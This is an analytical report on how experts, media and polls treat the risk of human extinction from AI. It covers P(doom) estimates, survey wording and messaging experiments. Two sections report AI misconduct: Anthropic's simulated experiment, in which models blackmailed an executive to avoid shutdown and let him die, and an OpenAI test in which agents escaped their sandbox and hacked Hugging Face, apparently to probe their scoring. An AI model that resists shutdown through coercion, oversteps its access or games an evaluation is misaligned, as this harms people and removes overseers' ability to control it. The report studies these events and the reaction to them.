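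NDTV then gives a second 10% figure as an example of a less alarming estimate, taken from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of more than 270 experts. The two figures describe very different events. The second is the chance that AI, over five years and without further safeguards, causes more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A severe cyberattack could cause losses on that scale without killing anyone. The study also counted policy advisers and governance specialists as experts, so its panel isn't comparable with a survey of AI researchers.

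Higher figures are also conditional. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70%.

| Whose estimate | Figure | Of what | By when | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None stated |
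| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | None stated | Somebody builds superintelligence |
| Marcus Williams | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| More than 270 experts, as NDTV reports them | 10% | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Within five years | No further safeguards |
| Median researcher, December 2024 | 10% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Any time | None |

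A guest's P(doom) can't replace a survey, even when the guest is eminent, because somebody chose the guest. Irving's 50% became known through the non-profit Palisade Research's video interviews with current and former employees of the three leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that the sample isn't representative. It found people through its own contacts, safety staff are overrepresented, and most of those who agreed had something to say. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are seriously worried, which people outside the industry often doubt, but they can't show how many are.

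### Do most experts see no imminent danger?

The Philadelphia Inquirer told readers the opposite, that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the entire species. It cites no survey for this, and no survey covered here asked the question in those terms.

The claim depends heavily on the word "imminent". The AI Impacts surveys asked about extinction at any time or within 100 years, never within five or ten. On timing, the answers mostly support the newspaper. As a group, the researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, which leaves little reason to expect a takeover next year. In 2023, more than half of those asked also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of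 AI research. And in another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, Portfolio reports. (This is apparently the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that AI Impacts criticises for its 4% response rate.)

A reader who forgets the word "imminent" will wrongly conclude that most experts dismiss the danger altogether. Half of the researchers in the newer survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a comparable loss of power. Someone can consistently give those odds, expect any such catastrophe to be decades away, and worry more about deepfakes in the meantime. In the same survey, 83% thought AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

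The claim of "no scientific support" is harder to test. AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are rough guesses, so in one sense there is no established science of extinction risk, but that also means no established science supports a confident forecast of safety. A few respected researchers now see a near-term danger. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His view alone can't refute a claim about what most experts think, but it would be worth mentioning in any article that makes such a claim.

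Expertise in building AI may not help much in judging its risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. Worried readers may conclude that sceptical researchers haven't studied the argument for concern, but sceptics can reply that people who study AI safety often chose to because they were already worried.

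### The blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which describes the experiment behind most stories about AI and blackmail. Its researchers put language models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm and gave each a harmless-sounding business goal. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Although nobody told the models to blackmail him, many threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, some of them in the great majority of runs.

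In a second scenario, the fictional executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic alert that would have brought rescuers. Most of the models cancelled the alert in at least some runs, leaving him to die in the scenario.

Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had built the scenario to leave the model few ways to protect its goal other than harm, and had put the two crucial facts close together, which a model might take as a hint. They called the server-room test even more contrived, and said they had seen no such behaviour in real use. Telling the models not to behave this way reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it. That is a better reason for concern than the headline result, because companies rely on such instructions.

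It's unclear whether the models took the scenario to be real. Claude, Anthropic's own model, blackmailed much more often when it wrote that the scenario was real than when it wrote that the scenario was probably a test. That counts against the sceptical reading that Claude was only acting out an obvious story. But what a model writes about its reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

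Popular accounts reported the models' behaviour but left out the simulated office setting. The new title of Drew Spartz's video replaced blackmail with "murder", which makes cancelling a rescue alert in a simulation sound like an attack on a living person. "AI Will Do Anything for Its Own Survival", a chapter heading for Tristan Harris's interview with Steven Bartlett, claims more than the experiment showed. The models often didn't choose harm, and those that did may have been pursuing survival only as a means to the business goal they had been given.

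Retellings can also make the result sound milder. The Philadelphia Inquirer writes that a chatbot "suggested it could resort to blackmail", but the models in the simulation actually sent the threats. Even a short account has room to say that the behaviour came from experiments. Yoshua Bengio did so in one sentence on the World Economic Forum's podcast, and Financial Express did so with the two words "simulated environments".

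### The break-in at Hugging Face

A year later, between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into a real company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited to investigate, published their own. SMARTmania summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded from the agents' behaviour and written reasoning that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

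Fortune's headline that month described a "rogue AI attack". The word "rogue" is accurate if it means that the agents did something their operators had neither ordered nor allowed. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that the OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know the break-in was happening, which is the detail that best supports the word. But many readers will take "rogue" to mean a machine that has turned against people, and METR found no such aim in the agents, which were trying to do well on a test.

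That motive is less sinister, but the event still isn't reassuring. The loss-of-control argument doesn't require an AI to hate humans, and an agent that breaks into a company to learn how it is being graded fits the argument closely. Sceptics can fairly answer that OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks and run them in a faulty enclosure, so the incident reveals as much about careless testing as about the agents.

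The shorter retellings were mostly right about the scale. The Los Angeles Times described "a swarm of 700 AI agents" at OpenAI that broke into a rival firm because they had a problem to solve. The number, the owner and the hack are correct, but the firm, Hugging Face, is better described as a host for other developers' models than as a rival to OpenAI, and the sentence omits that the agents were being tested. NDTV's version, in which hundreds of agents were "ganging up, breaking out of their testing environment" and attacking another AI firm, is more colourful but also more accurate, because the agents did coordinate and it includes the test. Both sentences omit that about 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join in.

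### Errors in both directions

Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report, made the clearest exaggeration in this coverage when it said that advanced models had already demonstrated recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. It presented this as being as well established as the attack on Hugging Face. According to Financial Express, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written only that internal results made him more confident that progress *could* extend into recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further that month and wrote that it was "starting to happen across the industry". Kommersant reported a prediction and a description of an early stage as a demonstrated ability.

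Reassuring accounts also contained errors, and events made some of them outdated. Financial Express, otherwise one of the most careful outlets, wrote in September that Anthropic's controlled experiments "do not show that today's AI systems can escape into the real world". This was true of the experiments, but two months earlier OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and reached a real company, so readers who took the sentence as a description of the world were misinformed. Anthropic's 2025 caveat that it knew of no such behaviour in real use is also out of date. Nobody has reported a deployed model using blackmail to avoid a shutdown, but AI agents have now misbehaved in other ways outside simulations.

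Researchers have also underestimated the speed of progress. In 2023, their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics by around 2050. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that people were already using AI to answer mathematical problems that had stood for decades. The next month, OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics manuscripts and warned that some of the results could contain errors. Even if mathematicians reject many of them, 2050 looks far too late. Kestin and Soares (2026) also note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters had expected.

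A sceptic who argued in 2023 that such abilities were decades away was therefore repeating the expert consensus accurately, but that consensus was wrong. This error is a reason to distrust the same researchers' dates for human-level AI, which have already moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest. It is a much weaker reason to distrust their 10% estimate for the risk of extinction, because people might still be able to control machines that can prove theorems sooner than expected.

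## What does the public believe about the risk?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI could endanger humanity, and about a third choose one of the stronger answers offered. More worry about hacking, lost jobs and misuse of AI than about extinction, and very few name AI as one of their top political issues. They agree more about what to do, with large majorities wanting independent safety standards and more federal regulation.

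### The polls of autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, soon after Evan Hubinger and a colleague who had just resigned from Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about the danger. The headline figures ranged from 33% to 73%.

The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and includes everyone who was very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The 33% comes from a poll that Ipsos ran for ABC and The Washington Post, covered in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). It is the share of adults who saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. Politico's figure is close to Quinnipiac's. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds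 of Politico's respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Public First, a London research firm, ran the poll for Politico.

Other pollsters asked about related subjects. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though that harm could range from a single injury to many deaths. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll about whether AI companies are doing enough to prevent serious harm to society. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked voters about superintelligence by name. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that the firm gave voters roughly the usual definition, but added science, strategy and persuasion as examples of what such an AI would do better than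 people. The examples of strategy and persuasion give voters a reason to doubt that people could control it.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry; even more worry that people will use AI to harm others |
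| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | 1,277 adults | Whether AI companies have gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society | 73% worry that they have not |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Bryson Gillette | Late September | 1,000 registered voters | Whether companies should build superintelligent AI, and how much control humans would keep | 58% oppose building it; 61% expect little or no control |
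| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | Risk that the growth of AI leads to human extinction | High risk 33% |

Four different findings in these polls share the figure 73%, so someone quoting it from memory can easily attach it to the wrong question. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about human survival. Reuters and Ipsos found that 73% worried that AI companies had done too little, and that 73% thought safe development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries. In ABC's poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems.

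The polls also sample people differently. Ipsos chose ABC's respondents from a panel it recruits at random, while YouGov's panel members volunteer, and YouGov weights their answers to match the adult population. The stated margins of error, 2 to 2.5 points for ABC, Politico and CBS, account for chance differences in who was sampled but not for the effect of question wording, which matters far more here.

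### How the wording changes the number

Quinnipiac's 73% combines two answers, and only 38% of people were very concerned. In Politico's poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain and 20% called the risk significant, for a total of 37%. ABC's figure is 33%. The Quinnipiac and ABC headline figures are 40 points apart, but the stronger answers in all three polls are within five points of one another.

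That agreement depends partly on which answers are counted. Politico's 37% also combines two answers, and its strongest answer alone got 17%. ABC's 33% may be a combination as well, because 聯合新聞網's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*, a Taiwanese summary of The Washington Post's report, describes it as the share who called the risk "high or very high". Counting different answers could make the three polls look far apart again. It is reasonable to conclude that roughly a third of Americans take the danger very seriously, but 33%, 37% and 38% don't measure the same thing.

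One difference is that Quinnipiac asked about a feeling and ABC asked for something closer to an estimate. A parent worried about a disease that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming her child would probably tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned and tell ABC that the risk was not high, without contradicting herself.

Questions that use "could" also get higher percentages than questions that use "will". Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% believed AI *could* threaten civilisation. Also in 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI *will* cause the end of the human race on Earth, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The questions differ in more than the verb, since a civilisation can collapse without everybody dying. But "could" is easy to accept, because even someone who thinks the chance is one in a million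 can truthfully say that it could happen.

Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, especially if they haven't thought about it before, which pollsters call agreement bias. Business Insider notes that the 61% in the Reuters poll who agreed that AI "could threaten civilisation" was nearly three times the share who disagreed, and agreement bias may explain part of that lead. Business Insider also changed the wording to "poses an existential threat to humanity", which is a stronger claim. Pollsters can counter agreement bias by offering both sides in the question. They can also vary the order of the answers, as Pew Research Center (2026) does when it asks Americans about the growing use of AI in daily life.

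Asking people about extinction prompts them to think about it. Many respondents have probably never considered whether AI might end humanity, and "somewhat concerned" is a polite and prudent answer to give a stranger. The 35% who chose it in Quinnipiac's poll are therefore much harder to interpret than the 38% who said they were very concerned.

Asking people for a number may have the largest effect on their answers. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* describes two surveys by the same researchers. In the first, people chose from a scale in words, and the researchers estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". The second, which was about the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%. The change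 of scale may not explain the whole difference, but it's unlikely that so many people changed their minds between the surveys.

The public's 15% is three times the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023, although the researchers' question also counted severe disempowerment, which should have raised their number. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap for AI in general. In the study, 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated 71 short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Overall, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely to come true, but less risky and more beneficial, than the public did. Sceptics of the public's fears can cite this as evidence that knowledge reassures people, but people who expect good things from AI may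 also be more likely to become AI researchers.

### How extinction ranks among other worries

A person can think extinction is possible and still worry more about other things. ABC's pollsters asked about several risks on the same scale, so the answers are easier to compare than results from separate polls.

| Share who see a high risk of AI... | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
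| hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| eliminating many jobs | 65% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| increasing economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| leading to human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Extinction comes last of these five, but respondents rated how high each risk is, not how much it matters. Someone might think job losses are very likely and extinction is unlikely but still want the government to spend more on preventing extinction.

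The hacking figure is hard to assign to one frame. Respondents may have been thinking of criminals who use AI, which is a present harm, or of the break-in at Hugging Face, which people who fear a loss of control cite as a warning. The figure may therefore include some worry about rogue AI that the extinction question did not measure.

When Quinnipiac asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS found the same order. The 52% don't necessarily hold the present-harms frame, because a person who fears misuse may be thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus.

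Most people think of other threats before AI when asked how humanity might end. In August 2025, 1,128 adult citizens picked up to three likely causes of human extinction for YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of these, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. YouGov found in 2023 that at least four possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did.

Chapman University researchers interviewed 1,221 adults in April 2026 for their annual survey of American fears of all kinds. Of those adults, 51.9% were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process. That fear ranked third, behind corrupt government officials (61.1%) and American involvement in another world war (58%). Harm to the economy from AI ranked seventh, at 49.7%. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report, says in its headline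 that AI had entered the top ten fears for the first time. The article explains that the researchers had never asked specifically about AI before, so nobody knows where those fears would have ranked in 2025.

Few voters choose candidates because of AI. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and listed AI, since 25% thought it likely but did not list AI.

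"Don't care" is too harsh a description of the other 25%. A voter who can pick only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care and still care a good deal about a third. Others may expect extinction only in the distant future, or doubt that any candidate could prevent it. But some people probably called extinction "likely" without much conviction. If 27% of voters really expected AI to kill everyone in their children's lifetime, more than 2% would probably say so and also rank AI among their top issues. Jain's poll predates both the break-in at Hugging Face and the September warnings, so AI may have become a bigger issue since then.

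### What people want done

Support for more AI regulation doesn't depend on believing that AI will cause human extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a reprint of ABC's full report, reports that two-thirds of Americans think the federal government does too little to regulate AI, and 22% think it does about the right amount. Twice as many people want more regulation as see a high risk of extinction. Many of those who want more regulation are presumably worried about jobs, hacking or electricity bills.

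Some of the biggest majorities come from questions that don't require people to give up much. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, but the question didn't specify any rules, so the result doesn't show which bill people would support. Quinnipiac's question about independent safety standards is better because it includes a trade-off. In that question, 86% favoured requiring companies to meet the standards even if that slows AI development.

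Support for stopping or pausing AI varies much more, mainly because pollsters offer different alternatives. In Politico's poll, 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said it should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS reports that very few people want to stop AI completely. Many of Politico's 48% might therefore have chosen to slow down if the poll had offered that option.

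In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of respondents said a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about four to one, but the remaining third were unsure or didn't answer.

Bryson Gillette's finding that 58% oppose building superintelligence is the closest of these results to a measure of support for the ban that Bernie Sanders wants. But a voter can oppose what companies are doing without wanting to make it a crime. The firm asked about companies, so the result also doesn't show what people would think of a government project.

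Distrust of the industry explains part of the demand for rules. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can distrust these leaders to handle the danger and still believe they are honest about it. Politico found that about half of Americans believe AI leaders are sincere when they warn that the technology could kill humanity, while only 26% think the warnings are marketing. The hype frame is therefore a minority view, at least of executives' motives.

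### Slower, but ahead of China

CBS reports that Americans want to slow AI down, but also that most think the country needs to develop AI to be competitive and must do so faster than China. The country could do both if its companies were far enough ahead. If they had a one-year lead, for example, they could spend three more months on safety tests and keep most of it.

Some people might also hope that both countries will slow down together, the aim of the treaty Sanders proposed. Others may want different speeds for different kinds of AI. CBS found optimism about medical and scientific breakthroughs, and a person could want rapid progress on cancer drugs but want companies to delay agents that act without supervision.

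Another possible explanation is that pollsters usually ask about China and about a slowdown in separate questions, so people can say yes to both without considering whether they conflict. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important for the United States to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

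That is strong evidence against the idea that most Americans hold the race frame, but a defender of that frame could object to the question, since hardly anyone wants to reject the words "safely and responsibly". House Speaker Mike Johnson, who argues that China would overtake America during a moratorium, might say that the poll should have asked people to choose between an American system built in a hurry and a Chinese one. Fewer people would probably choose caution then. A pollster could test this by giving each version to a random half of the sample.

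### Has fear grown since 2023?

Polls can show a trend in public opinion only if they repeat a question word for word, and the best repeated questions on this topic are about AI in general. Comparing questions with different wording can give conflicting results. Fear of extinction appears to have surged if YouGov's 46% from 2023 is compared with Quinnipiac's 73% from 2026, but it appears almost unchanged if Reuters' 61% from 2023 is compared with the 63% in Politico's poll who saw at least a moderate risk.

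Napolitan News Service (2025) has asked registered voters three times whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America.

| Date | Good | Bad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 35% | 34% | +1 |
| July 2025 | 48% | 28% | +20 |
| December 2025 | 41% | 40% | +1 |

Opinion warmed a great deal and then cooled within five months, so the first and last rows look similar despite being two and a half years apart. Each side also grew by six points between 2023 and the end of 2025, because fewer voters were neutral or unsure.

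Gallup (2026), which surveys Americans with Bentley University, similarly found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most clearly among young adults. News coverage of AI became more negative after ChatGPT launched, but public attitudes have not steadily worsened since then.

Two polls found little change in public opinion of AI during 2026. Quinnipiac found in September that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, little changed from March. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 39% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 18% a positive one, the same as in the spring. According to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the later interviews ran from mid-June to 19 July, so nearly all of them came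 before OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Quinnipiac's September poll came after that discovery and after the resignations and warnings, but it showed no jump, which suggests that those events hadn't changed people's overall view of AI.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollsters first asked in March. If the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277, chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference. It would take several more polls to show that the increase was real.

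Even a repeated question can give a misleading trend if the pollster changes how it reaches people. Pew's panel answered entirely online from October 2016 to June 2024, but in 2026 a few members answered by telephone. People may answer a live interviewer differently than they answer online, though so few answered by telephone that the effect on Pew's totals is probably small.

Fear of extinction could still have risen sharply while general opinion stayed flat. Someone who already thought in March that AI would do more harm than good would give the same answer in September, even if they had become more alarmed. YouGov could test this by asking a new sample its 2023 question with identical wording.

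### Democrats, Republicans and the young

Donald Trump's voters were more worried about AI than Joe Biden's in 2023, but less worried than Kamala Harris's in 2026. In 2023, Business Insider reported that 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 thought AI posed risks to civilisation, compared with 60% of Biden's voters. In Politico's 2026 poll, 70% of people who had voted for Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump's voters.

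The questions and the groups of voters differed, so the neat reversal may be partly a coincidence. But a real change is also plausible. By September 2026 Trump was calling the warnings a conspiracy, and some of his supporters may have adopted his view. Democrats may also have become more suspicious of an industry whose leaders appeared beside him at the White House. Researchers would need to interview the same people before and after such events to tell these explanations apart.

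The size of the party gap depends on which answer you count. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that, in Politico's results, 17% of both Harris and Trump voters thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. The gap comes mainly from people who called the risk significant, who made up 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded that AI was not a polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A CBS poll also found that views of AI did not closely follow party or age, and that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about it in other ways too.

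ABC found that 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Among Republicans, 80% of those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement and 49% of the rest approved of his handling of AI, which works out to roughly two-thirds of all Republicans. If that estimate is right, at least a fifth of Republicans approve of his handling of AI and also think the government regulates it too little. Some of them may blame Congress for the lack of regulation, or may simply like the president.

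In Politico's poll, 22% of all adults didn't know whether AI development should pause, compared with 16% of Trump voters and 13% of Harris voters. People who voted for neither candidate, many of whom presumably didn't vote at all, must therefore have been unsure much more often than either group.

Young Americans are more negative about AI than older Americans. ABC found that 65% of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. This doesn't fit the theory that people fear AI because they are unfamiliar with it. Chapman's researchers did find that weekly AI users were less likely than people who never used it to fear its effect on politics (46% against 55%), but that is only a correlation. Concern about jobs may matter more to young people's views. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, reported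 that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and that Gen Z, the generation now entering the workforce, was the most pessimistic about this.

None of this shows that young people are more afraid of extinction. In the survey about the Statement on AI Risk, adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although most of them still agreed. A young person who can't find a first job may dislike AI intensely but have no opinion about superintelligence.

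### Other countries

In Russia, by contrast, older people are more worried than younger people, at least about losing control of AI. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports on an online survey of 1,800 adults conducted from 3 to 6 November 2026. Pollsters asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. Among people aged 18 to 29, 49% said justified, and the share rose with each age group to 68% of those over 60.

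The Russian question is a good example of balanced wording because agreeing with one side meant rejecting the other. Still, 59% thought the fears were justified (18% chose "definitely justified" and 41% "rather justified"), which the newspaper rounded up to "more than 60%". Another 31% called the fears exaggerated. The survey did not include a question about extinction, and people can expect a loss of control without expecting it to be permanent.

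In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked everyone the same question at the same time, as a fair comparison between countries requires. Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to the government or to companies, and worked nationally or internationally.

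This method, called a conjoint experiment, makes people weigh one good thing against another, which avoids much of the easy agreement found in ordinary polls. Proposals that put safety first beat those that put innovation first by 12 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 44%. That lead is about four times as large as the preference for government over companies or for international over national rules, but far smaller than the 50-point lead (73% to 23%) in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, where people had nothing else to weigh.

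The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may care more about growth driven by technology. But support for regulating AI in general was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and Chinese respondents wanted their own government to set the rules.

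People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Support for international regulation was weaker in China and the United States, where treaties would matter most. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. The experiment was about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so people might answer differently about superintelligence, where one country's mistake could harm everyone. Even for the uses in the experiment, people put safety first more strongly if they thought AI was more risky and unpredictable, while their position on the political left or right made no difference.

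## Do these messages change people's minds?

Most experiments with headlines, articles, videos and a public lecture found that a single warning about AI can change what people say about the risk a few minutes later, usually by a modest amount. None of the experiments described here used a two-hour podcast, and the only one with a follow-up weeks later found no lasting effect on participants' policy views.

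### Why worried listeners don't prove that podcasts work

People who choose a podcast about AI and extinction probably differ from other people before they listen. The audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026 shows how large this self-selection can be. Attendees who completed surveys both before and after the talk initially put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 50.5% on average, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. Anyone who had surveyed them only afterwards might have attributed their existing worry to the talk.

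Events also make it hard to tell whether a message changed someone's mind. The Diary of a CEO released its interview with Daniel Kokotajlo on 13 July 2026, the last day of the break-in at Hugging Face. The public learned of the break-in three days later, and in September people inside the AI companies warned of extinction. If a July viewer was much more worried by the end of September, Kokotajlo may have persuaded him, but he would probably have heard about the break-in without watching the interview.

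Comparing him with someone who didn't watch doesn't solve this, because a person who follows AI closely is more likely both to watch Kokotajlo and to read about the attack. Producers also have good reason to book AI guests when AI is in the news.

The same difficulty affects the best evidence that more people now connect AI with extinction. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, and counted how many mention AI, robots or computers unprompted. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026.

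The latest survey had 300 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so they may not represent the US public. But if the December survey was the same size, chance alone is unlikely to explain a ten-point rise. The article suggests that faster AI progress and the "rogue AI summer", along with the media attention it got, may have caused the rise. That may well be right, but the survey can't separate the effect of the events from the effect of the coverage.

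A randomised experiment can test whether a message changes people's minds. If researchers randomly choose who sees the message, people who were already worried should be spread evenly between the groups, and the news reaches both groups.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

People who use the present-harms frame often object that talk of extinction distracts from what AI is doing now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* argued more mildly that the wonderful stories in books about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

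If reading about extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms, it should make them take bias, misinformation and lost jobs less seriously. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that prediction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments on Prolific between February and June 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

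Each participant saw either five headlines with short opening texts or nothing. The headlines were about AI's existential risk for one group, its immediate risks for another and its benefits for a third. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

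The table compares people who saw the extinction headlines with people who saw none. "Clear" marks results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold three or four would look significant by chance even if all of them were false.

| What people rated | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
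|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (clear) | – | +0.25 (clear) |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (clear) | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading a few headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale. That is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one step and the rest not changing their rating. The effect was too small to turn a typical reader from a sceptic into a believer.

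The best evidence for distraction is the −0.42 from the second study, in which people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The result narrowly missed the significance threshold after the correction, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Every other number for immediate harm is positive, which suggests that a frightening story about one danger of AI may make its other dangers seem more plausible.

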